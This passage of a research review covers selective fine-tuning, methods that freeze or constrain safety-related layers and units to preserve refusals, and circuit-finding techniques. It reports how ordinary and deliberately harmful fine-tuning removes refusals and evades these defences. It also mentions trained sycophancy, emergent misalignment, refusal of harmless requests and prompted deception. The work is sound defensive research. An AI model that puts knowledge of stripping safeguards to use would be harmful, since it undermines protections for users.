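They then fine-tuned on business questions in five languages, with worked reasoning in the same language as the question. In the selective runs, they trained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B and only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B. In the control runs, they trained a random subset of layers. The tests below used other subjects from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, with English instructions, and MGSM mathematics problems, with everything in one language. Consistency is the share of answers in the intended language.

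| Model and training | MMLU consistency | MMLU accuracy | MGSM consistency | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 8.4% | 60.5% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen, full | 99.9% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen, selective | 99.6% | 74.4% | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen, random layers | 98.3% | 1.7% | 65.9% | 0.1% |
| Bloom, before | 29.5% | 22.3% | 34.0% | 0.7% |
| Bloom, full | 99.9% | 33.7% | 100% | 1.5% |
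| Bloom, selective | 98.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Bloom, random layers | 55.6% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 0.0% |

Selective training corrected the language almost as well as full fine-tuning while updating only 1.5 billion of Qwen's 32 billion parameters. It improved accuracy on MMLU less, and Bloom's accuracy fell slightly. It did better than full fine-tuning when the prompt also contained misleading English answers, with Qwen keeping to the intended language 97.6% of the time instead of 76.0%.

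The random runs failed too completely to be decisive evidence for the choice of layers. After random training, Qwen answered only 0.4% of the English mathematics problems correctly, so the training had broken the model, not just missed the right layers. Some runs that trained only late layers also broke it. After five epochs, Qwen's average accuracy was 76.8% with the last two layers trained, 40.7% with three, 2.1% with four and 58.5% with five. These erratic results suggest that training was unstable, which may also explain part of the collapse in the random runs. The logit lens identified only a region after layer 55, and it took trial runs to narrow this to two layers. The paper is inconsistent about this number, since its appendix recommends three.

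Tamo and colleagues also checked that the middle layers still represented the prompts as before. This was guaranteed, because those layers were frozen and sit below every trained layer, so they compute exactly the same vectors for the same prompt. This is an advantage of training late layers. Once the model starts writing, though, its new words are fed back in as input, so the frozen layers may process different text than they would have before training.

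### Where fine-tuning puts a behaviour

We can describe where a behaviour arises by its depth in the network, and also by whether it arises while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. A transformer stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through these vectors, so *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) exchanged caches between a model and its fine-tuned version.

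They used LoRA to teach 12 behaviours to each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four were conventions: always answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite instructions not to. Four were dispositions, namely sycophancy and three cases of emergent misalignment. The other four were capabilities, such as extracting records in a house format and converting Georgian spelling into phonetic symbols.

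If the original model shows the behaviour when it writes from the tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient. If the tuned model loses the behaviour when it writes from the original's cache, it relies on its own cache. Conventions and dispositions mostly passed both tests. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice and never before it. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned cache throughout. Capabilities mostly failed both tests. The original model extracted no records correctly with the tuned cache, and the tuned model usually kept its skill when it used the original's cache of the prompt. For these skills, the changed weights have their effect mainly while the model is writing.

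Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the chat formatting and the last token before the answer. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA can act at these tokens as a learned instruction that switches on an ability the original model already had. Explicit prompting could indeed produce all four conventions.

The cache exchange shows that where a behaviour is located depends on the training recipe as well as on the behaviour, although it can't identify layers because the cache contains keys and values from all of them. After LoRA training at the standard learning rate, Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it used the original model's cache of the prompt. After training at a rate 20 times higher, 86% of its answers were still in German. The LinguaMap experiment also supports this, because the model learned to switch languages even though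 the prompt's keys and values could change only in the last two layers. Finding where one training run put a behaviour therefore doesn't establish that another run has to put it there.

### Why a layer is a blunt unit

Even the right layer contains far more than the target behaviour. The last layer of Bloom helps to produce every answer, including those in English, which was not among the training languages. After five epochs of training that layer alone, the share of English questions that Bloom answered in English fell from 99.0% to 87.5% on a set of MMLU questions. With the last five layers trained, it fell to 53.9%. Unlike a new head, a trained late layer offers no separate path for the old outputs. (Developers can also choose layers to protect rather than to train, as in the work on "safety layers" covered in the next section.)

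Freezing the early layers preserves their features but not the use that later layers make of them. Suppose the frozen part of a model computes two features: a = 1 when the user makes a claim, and b = 1 when the subject is geography. A late layer adds them into a tendency to agree:

s = p·a + q·b

Both weights start at zero, and the developer trains the model to agree with claims about geography, with a target of s = 1. Every training example has a = b = 1, so the two weights receive identical gradients and both end at 0.5. A claim about history has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives s = 0.5. The model is now half as inclined to agree with claims about history as with claims about geography, although it never trained on history and its early layers are unchanged.

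Training on geography claims makes real models more sycophantic about other subjects, and Loos and Eberle used this spread to measure sycophancy. They trained LoRA in all layers, so their result doesn't show that this mechanism was responsible. But freezing the lower layers cannot prevent this kind of spread, and neither would training a smaller component in the late layer if that component read both features.

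## Does freezing safety-related parts keep a model safe during later training?

Developers usually want a model to keep refusing dangerous requests, whatever else they teach it. Methods for protecting refusals therefore reverse the selection described so far. The developer finds the parts responsible for refusing, freezes them and trains the rest.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) fine-tuned two aligned models (already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests) on general collections of instructions and answers. They then sent the models dangerous requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share of highly harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on the Alpaca collection, and from 3% to 37.2% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on the Dolly collection.

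This kind of erosion is accidental, but someone can also remove refusals on purpose by training the model on harmful examples. A defence that works against accidental erosion may fail against deliberate removal, because an attacker can look for ways around it.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, give a reason why ordinary data affect refusals at all. In a linear layer, the gradient is G·Xᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs and G records how the loss changes with its outputs. Let W_S be the part of the weights that responds most strongly to harmful prompts. Its overlap with the gradient has a lower bound:

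‖W_S · (G Xᵀ)ᵀ‖ ≥ ‖W_S X‖ · σ_min(G)

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which a matrix scales any vector. If ordinary prompts also activate W_S and σ_min(G) is above zero, training must affect directions that W_S uses. Some shared activation is hard to avoid because a model has to understand a request before it can judge whether to refuse it.

### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, trace refusals to a contiguous block of middle layers, which they find in two stages. They first take the vector at the last token of a question, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens, and compare it between pairs of questions at every layer. Some pairs consist of two ordinary questions and others of an ordinary question and a malicious one. In the early layers, the vectors are about equally similar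 in both kinds of pair. Somewhere in the middle, the vectors in the mixed pairs start to diverge much more than those in the ordinary pairs, and the gap then levels off. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the comparison and found the same gap.

The gap shows only roughly where the block is, so Li, Yao and colleagues find its edges in a second stage by measuring over-refusal, which is when a model rejects harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They multiply the weights in a range of layers by a constant greater than one, measure over-refusal, and widen the range one layer at a time. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, adding a safety-related layer makes the model refuse more, while adding an unrelated one weakens the effect. The resulting blocks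 were layers 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 11 of 18 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini.

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) sets the gradient in this block to zero and trains every other layer. The *Safety Layers* paper reports that SPPFT preserved refusals far better than full fine-tuning, performed about as well on the new task, and used less computation.

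Only the first stage has been independently reproduced. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran this stage with ten sets of prompts and found consistent layers. They could not reproduce the second stage's over-refusal measurements, and they did not find a unique block of layers across three different datasets. This is a problem for SPPFT because the second stage decides which layers to freeze.

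Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the gap, because it was missing from the pretrained versions of the models. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes worked nearly as well on models without safety training. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.907 to 0.944 in three such models and 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned counterparts. The two findings are compatible, since a probe can pick out a small part of the vector that hardly affects the overall similarity. Together they suggest that a model can largely recognise harm after pretraining, and that safety training teaches it to act on what it recognises. In that case, freezing the layers where recognition shows up doesn't guarantee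 that later layers will keep producing refusals.

### Exclusive, complex and redundant units

Li and Kim looked for safety-related parts smaller than a layer. They reasoned that a model only has to learn from safety training whether to comply or refuse, plus a few stock ways to refuse, so a small number of components should be enough. These components, which they call units, are individual neurons and channels in the attention and MLP blocks.

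Li and Kim gave each unit one score for safety and another for utility (general usefulness), based on how much its activation varied across prompts of each kind. Exclusive safety units score high on safety relative to utility, and exclusive utility units show the reverse. Redundant units score low on both. The rest, about 70% of Llama-2-7B-Chat, are complex units that serve both purposes. To test the labels, they removed one group at a time. The last column below shows results without a system prompt, the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation.

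| Units removed | Share of all units | Average accuracy on six tasks | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 18% |
| Exclusive safety | 1.3% | 56.9% | 84% |
| Exclusive utility | 13.3% | 42.7% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 19% |

The safety units clearly matter for refusals and little else. "Exclusive" is too strong for the utility units, whose removal also weakened refusals considerably.

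When Li and Kim fine-tuned the model on Dolly and scored the units again, more than half of the exclusive safety units had become complex units, and some complex units had become exclusive utility units. Training had apparently repurposed parts that supported refusals. They therefore froze all the exclusive safety units and the top 6% of complex units, about 7.5% of the model, and fine-tuned the rest. In a second version they froze every safety and complex unit, which in Llama-2 leaves under 30% of the units to train. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

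| Model and training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | 7.5% frozen | All safety and complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing 7.5% of Llama-2 prevented about half of the increase in harmful replies. In Llama-3, where Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers to save computation, it prevented only about a fifth to a quarter. They doubled the epochs for the runs with frozen units so that the final training loss was at least as low as with full fine-tuning, so the protection doesn't come from the model learning the new data less well.

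The safety benefit of freezing might still come from training fewer weights, wherever they are. Li and Kim argue against this because LoRA trains far fewer parameters, yet left Llama-2 with more harmful replies (27.2% after training on Dolly) than full fine-tuning did. But LoRA can change the output of every layer it is attached to, so freezing a random 7.5% of the units would have been a more direct test.

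Li and Kim also tried the reverse, training only the units they judged redundant. They fine-tuned this 20% of units on Alpaca and froze the rest of the original Llama-7B, which had no chat training. They call the redundant units an "alignment budget", meaning spare capacity that can learn new behaviour without an "alignment tax", a loss of existing skills.

| Llama-7B | School mathematics | General knowledge (MMLU) | Helpfulness score, first reply |
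|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2% | 32.2% | 1.32 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 37.8% | 2.83 |
| Redundant units only | 13.4% | 33.7% | 3.50 |

Training only the redundant units was enough to make the model more helpful, and its mathematics improved. However, there was little loss to prevent, since full fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score by only 0.4 percentage points and improved the other seven test scores. Training only the redundant units also missed most of the gain in general knowledge from full fine-tuning. Li and Kim used general instruction training, and they expect safety training to work the same way but did not test it.

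### When ordinary training overwhelms the freeze

An earlier experiment on the same chat model gave a much less encouraging result. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored individual weights (which they call neurons) for their importance to refusals. They froze the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a few Alpaca examples. The figures are the share of harmful requests the model then failed to refuse.

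| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The paper calls this a fine-tuning attack, but the training examples were ordinary, so the training eroded safety by accident. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. This is plausible because trained weights can still affect frozen ones through the residual stream, as in Aguilar's experiments.

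The results of Wei and colleagues probably differ from Li and Kim's only in degree. Both teams fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca and detected refusals by matching phrases. But full fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered to only 5.3% in Li and Kim's experiment, compared with 94% in Wei and colleagues', so the latter's training was evidently far more destructive. When Wei and colleagues trained on just 10 examples, which did less damage, freezing helped in their experiment too. Freezing seems to slow the erosion of refusals but not to limit how far it can go.

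Freezing may fail partly because developers cannot reliably identify the safety-related parts. Li, Su and colleagues tested several methods of locating these parts, each on ten sets of harmful prompts. For each method, they divided the number of components identified with every set by the number identified with at least one set, so perfect agreement would give 1. The result was between 0.28 and 0.46 for one of the scores that Wei and colleagues used, and between 0.48 and 0.62 for a method that selects whole rows and columns of weight matrices. The second range fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they excluded components that ordinary tasks also use. This measure is strict, since a component counts as a disagreement if it is identified with nine sets but not the tenth. Still, a developer who uses one set of prompts to decide what to freeze may leave out parts that matter for another kind of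 harm.

### Deliberate removal

Freezing works much worse when the training data are deliberately harmful. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the published SPPFT blocks in all four models. Before training, the models refused more than 92% of harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on harmful examples with the blocks frozen, they refused between 0% and 19%, and no model did clearly better with the published block frozen than with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere. Lee, Lee and colleagues say the original evaluation used only ordinary data and data with a hidden trigger, but Baek's slides also list harmful data among the tests and report a much lower rate of harmful replies than with full fine-tuning.

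They also tried to locate the damage directly, using a form of activation patching. They ran the same text through a model's versions from before and after harmful training, copied the whole state of one layer from the earlier version into the later one, and noted the first layer at which this restored refusals. Then they froze everything up to that layer and repeated the harmful training. In all six models tested, refusals again fell to nearly zero. When they repeated the search, the first layer that restored refusals was now above the frozen ones.

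The location depended on the training run, as it did for the behaviours that Loos and Eberle traced. The models largely kept their ability to recognise harmful prompts. In models that hardly ever refused, probes trained on the original models still separated the two kinds of prompt, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995.

A separate classifier rated fewer replies unsafe in all six models when the located layers were frozen. Some replies contained no standard refusal but were still safe, because they included a warning or commented on the request without helping. The share of these replies rose from 7% to 30% with freezing. Counting only refusal phrases therefore understates how much safety freezing preserved, though most models still gave many unsafe answers.

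The same method worked much better when harmful data was included by accident. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 95 ordinary examples and five harmful ones, as might happen if a customer's data contained a few bad items. In the table, a lower task loss means the model learned the ordinary examples better.

| Training with 5% harmful data | Harmful requests refused | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
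| None (original model) | 92–96% | 1.94 |
| All layers | 0–10% | 1.44–1.53 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 74–92% | 1.52–1.56 |
| Last 18 layers frozen | 2–6% | 1.35–1.37 |

This comparison is well controlled because both frozen runs trained the same number of layers. The choice of layers made nearly all the difference to refusals, and freezing the right ones sacrificed only some of the learning. But the method works only in a narrow range of conditions. When 15% of the data was harmful, freezing the same layers kept refusals at only 8–14%, so the method doesn't protect against anyone who can choose the data.

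### Limiting or repairing the update

Instead of freezing weights, a developer can let them change but restrict the direction of the change. SaLoRA does this with a fixed matrix C placed after the usual LoRA product:

h = W′x + C·B·A·x, with C = I − U·Uᵀ

The columns of U are the main directions in the layer's original output when it processes about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. Multiplying by C removes any part of the adapter's output that lies along these directions. If U contained only the direction (1, 0) and the adapter produced (3, 4), the layer would add only (0, 4). The paper sets W′ so that the layer initially computes exactly what it did before.

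Li, Si and colleagues report that SaLoRA kept models safer than other adapter methods did, with comparable or better results on the new tasks. However, the guarantee applies only to what each adapter adds. Adapters in earlier layers change a later layer's input x, so W′x can still shift along the protected directions.

Researchers designed SaLoRA after finding that ordinary LoRA training reduced the accuracy of a fixed safety probe by more than 10% at every layer. They took the drop as a sign that the model's safety features had changed. Later results from Lee, Lee and colleagues suggest that the change may be less severe. In their harmful runs, a fixed probe often misclassified prompts because all its scores had shifted together, but it still usually scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. Moving the probe's threshold recovered some of the lost accuracy. A drop in accuracy alone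 therefore doesn't show that the model can no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Other methods take their reference direction from the weights. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and treats the difference as a safety subspace. After training, it projects a LoRA update onto that subspace if the update differs too much from it. AsFT applies a similar constraint during training, keeping each gradient step in line with the safety direction. Both methods need a suitable unaligned version of the model, which developers don't always release.

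Lee, Lee and colleagues tested a projection like Safe LoRA's on models trained only on harmful data. The projection restored refusals to 88–96%. Shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction restored them to only 48–78%, so the direction mattered. But the projection removed more than 80% of the update's size, and because the training data contained nothing useful, the test couldn't measure how much legitimate learning would survive. Projection did no better than simple shrinking against harmful training adapted to evade a related repair.

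Repairs after fine-tuning can also be limited to selected parts. SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) finds fine-tuned layers that deviate from a safety subspace and merges only those with the corresponding layers of a safer model. Neuron-level methods repair smaller parts. One of them, NLSR, builds an especially safe reference model, uses it to find safety-critical parts of the LoRA weights and patches those that fine-tuning has damaged. The parts it chooses may depend heavily on the prompts. In a comparison by Li, Su and colleagues, agreement between the parts it chose across ten datasets was 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.01 for Mistral-7B.

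A gentler option is to slow learning in sensitive parts instead of freezing them. *Towards Secure Tuning* (2024) gives the modules that tolerate change a normal learning rate and all others a smaller one. With ordinary training data, this lowered the harmfulness of replies by an average of 1.45 points on a five-point scale. A developer can also use safety-related layers to screen the data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* finds that ordinary-looking datasets often contain examples that weaken refusals, and uses the vectors in these layers to detect such examples before training. This addresses accidental weakening of refusals but does not stop someone who wants to train on harmful examples.

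All these methods try to protect or repair the small part of the network that refusals depend on. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) instead tries to remove that dependence during safety training. It freezes the neurons most important for refusals and then gradually deletes them, starting with the most important, so that other parts of the network have to learn to refuse. The paper reports that attacks that rely on safety being concentrated in a few neurons then stop working. This does not show that the model would resist later fine-tuning, because new training can change the parts that have taken over.

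## How are the parts of a network behind a behaviour found?

Training or freezing selected parts can only work if the right parts are selected. Researchers look for them in two main ways. One is to change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output, which tests whether a part causes the behaviour. The other is to look for activity that correlates with the behaviour, which is easier but gives weaker evidence.

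### Patching with paired prompts

Activation patching is the standard causal test. It needs pairs of prompts that differ in one controlled way and call for different answers. For example, the clean prompt "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt that should continue with "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The procedure has four steps:

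1. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much the output changes. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the output head's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.
4. Repeat this for every component and average over many pairs.

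The result is one number per component. This method tests whether the model needs the component. Researchers can also start from the corrupted prompt and restore a clean activation, which tests whether that is enough to bring back the right answer.

The corrupted prompt partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the corrupted prompt contains a random name, the experiment measures the model's preference for the right name over a random one. This task is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence, and different components may be responsible for it.

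In ordinary activation patching, the model recomputes everything after the patched component, so the score includes indirect effects through later layers. Path patching can exclude these indirect effects. Chen, Huang and colleagues used it to choose their sycophancy heads, with one prompt in which the user doubts an answer and another in which the user agrees with it. They replaced one head's output and held all other components at their original values, so only the head's direct effect could reach the model's output.

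Exact patching is slow because each item tested needs its own forward pass (a run of the model on a prompt). These items can be edges, the connections between components, and even GPT-2 Small has about 10,000 of them, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes ACDC as a search method that tests edges one at a time, deletes each one the task doesn't need, and returns the rest.

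### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂M/∂a

where a is the component's activation and M is the output score, such as the logit difference. Two forward passes supply both activations for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. If a head has a clean activation of 1.2, a corrupted activation of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.5, its estimated effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

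The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two activations. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at the corrupted activation but falls steadily to zero at the clean one. The average gradient is then 0.25 and the true effect is 0.2, half the estimate. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean runs. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG, a version of this method for edges, as its default.

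Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature of the output score, measured through the whole network, was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the patched neuron by itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang instead compute the curvature through the whole network with one extra backward pass, then divide the resulting correction by the original estimate to get a reliability score. In the example above, the correction is −0.2 and the score is 0.5, which means the estimate may be badly off. Researchers can screen all components with little compute and then correct only those with high scores.

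### Learning a mask

Patching scores components one at a time, whereas a learned mask tests many together. Each component gets a mask value m between 0 and 1. In the usual version, a component with m = 1 works normally, and one with m = 0 has its activation replaced by a corrupted or average value. The model's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

task loss + λ · Σ m

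The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes mask values towards zero unless the task needs the corresponding components. A larger λ gives a smaller set of components. The method needs a differentiable measure of the behaviour and a training run for each value of λ.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a variant to find components that help with mathematical reasoning. Their mask covers MLP neurons and the query, key and value parts of attention heads. A mask value of 1 doubles a component's output, and 0 leaves it unchanged. The task loss is the logit of an undesired next word minus that of a desired one. They trained the mask for up to 50 epochs and chose λ by trying several values. This finds components that help when amplified, which are not necessarily the ones the model depends on most.

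*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. It gives each component a score and, at every training step, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, with k chosen at random. Because the scores have to work for every k, one run ranks all the components and yields circuits of any size.

### Working without paired prompts

Good pairs are easy to write for a template like the apple sentence but hard to write for ordinary text. It is not obvious, for example, how to change a restaurant review so that only its sentiment differs. Contextual decomposition can avoid the problem by comparing each activation with an average. It splits the activation of a head on input x into two parts:

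a(x) = μ + β(x)

Here μ is the head's average activation and β(x) is what the input x adds to it. The method carries the two parts through the rest of the network separately to estimate how much of the output comes from β. The original version still computed μ from carefully matched examples. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged over ordinary labelled texts, with equal numbers for each label so that the average would not favour any label.

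A head's score was how much its β raised the correct label compared with the other labels. The heads that scored highest at the output became the targets of the next round, a search for earlier heads that contribute to them. For sentiment in Indonesian text, removing the weakest heads after several rounds left about 63 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B.

Another approach combines a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used this combination on sycophancy in Gemma-2 models:

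1. They ran sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers through the model and encoded the inputs to several MLP blocks as sparse features.
2. They trained a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the strength of each feature.
3. They used the autoencoder's decoder to turn the probe's weights back into a score for each position in the model's own vectors.
4. They kept the highest-scoring positions that together made up 20% of the total score, which was about 3% of all positions.

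The paper calls these positions MLP neurons, but they are positions in the vectors that enter and leave the block, not the hidden units that other studies call neurons. This is because the paper trains the matching columns of the matrices that lead into the block and the matching rows of the matrix that leads out.

This procedure needs only labelled answers and a ready-made autoencoder, but nothing in its four steps tests whether the selected positions affect the output.

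### Why a part can predict a behaviour without causing it

Suppose one neuron detects that a user has stated an opinion, and later layers use its output to determine whether the model agrees. A second neuron responds to the words "I think", but later layers don't use its output for this. Both predict sycophantic answers, so a probe may give weight to either, but changing the second would not affect the answers.

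Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how common this is. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a truthfulness probe developed by earlier researchers. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, first by how closely each feature matched the probe's direction and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

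They then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on half the data and tested on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). The probe's features were therefore much better than a random choice, but many of them had little influence on the answer.

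### When one component can stand in for another

Causal tests can also miss important parts, for example when either of two heads is enough to produce the correct output.

| Heads patched | Output score | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, patching corrupted activations into one head at a time leaves the answer unchanged, so neither head appears to matter. Restoring either head in a corrupted run reveals both, because the answer comes back each time. But restoring one head at a time fails when the task needs both, because the answer doesn't come back.

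Real models have this kind of redundancy. GPT-2 Small has a group of heads that copy the right name in the IOI task, and backup heads that take over when the main ones stop working. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary patching gave the main heads a score of only 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When later components were held at their clean values so that they could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

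Testing every possible combination of heads is impractical, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a method called JuntaLearner to find sets of heads that matter together. It patches large sets first and then smaller ones. On average, over five tasks in three models, its choices were hardly better than those from exact patching of single heads. Removing the chosen heads caused damage of 0.65 for JuntaLearner and 0.64 for single patching, on a scale where 1 is the damage from patching every head. Redundancy can badly distort the ranking of heads in a particular circuit, but it did not make single patching useless in these tests. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took at most 16 minutes per task and exact patching took 97.

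### Testing a proposed circuit

Once a method has returned a circuit, researchers can test it as a whole. For faithfulness, they keep only the circuit and replace the activations of everything else. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full model) − M(nothing))

where M(nothing) is the score when they replace every component's activation. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it does as well as the full model.

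In a knockout test, researchers remove the circuit and leave the rest. The two tests can give different results. In the example with two heads, a circuit that contains only head A is perfectly faithful, but knocking it out has no effect because head B takes over. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to change a behaviour by training the circuit, because the untrained backup may continue to produce the old behaviour.

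Nur'aini and colleagues ran both tests on their sentiment circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, which they had found using only Indonesian text. As a control, they used an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. They defined faithfulness as the accuracy with only the selected heads active, divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Heads | Language | Accuracy kept with only these heads | Accuracy lost without them |
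|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Indonesian | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Random | Indonesian | 43.0% | 14.1% |
| Circuit | Buginese | 102.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | Buginese | 87.8% | 1.5% |

The random heads score surprisingly well in Buginese when they are the only ones active. This measure does not subtract the score of a model with no working heads, so it includes correct guesses. The knockout test separates the circuit from the random heads much more clearly.

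Neither test shows whether the circuit is specific to the task, because removing parts that the model uses for everything would also destroy the target behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by one version of EAP-IG did about as much damage on four of five tasks as removing those found by the best methods. But after the subtraction, that version's score was negative on three tasks, because many of the same heads ranked highly for several tasks. This may be the most informative test for selective training, since changes to shared heads are likely to affect other tasks.

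A circuit should also be stable across different samples of the data, but the safety-related parts discussed earlier often were not. An edge's estimated effect can be positive in one sample and negative in another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team addressed this by re-estimating the effects on many resamples of the training data and dropping the edges whose sign kept changing.

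Different methods can also give different estimates of how many parts a behaviour needs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from ACDC kept 79–99% of the accuracy of the four larger models tested. EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15% and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful.

### How well do current methods work?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues compares methods on the same data across four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One of its two scores is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The table shows this score for some of the methods.

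| Method | Unit selected | GPT-2, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | Edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | Edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching | Whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| With integrated gradients | Whole components | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

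Edge methods scored almost perfectly on the templated tasks but did worse on the harder science questions. Methods that select whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) did much worse than edge methods, partly because the benchmark counts every outgoing edge of a component towards the size of the circuit. The difference still matters for selective training, because a developer trains a component's weights and usually cannot restrict the change to one of its outgoing edges.

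Exact patching was not always best. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes did worse because they had used fewer examples for it, as it was slow, and because effects measured one at a time do not always add up.

In a separate part of the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features matched individual concepts no better than individual positions in the model's vectors did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar result for transcoders, a related kind of learned dictionary. Neurons detected most concepts at least as well as these dictionaries did, but were worse at detecting very specific ones, such as particular pairs of words. This helps selective training, because a neuron has its own weights to train, whereas a learned feature usually involves many neurons.

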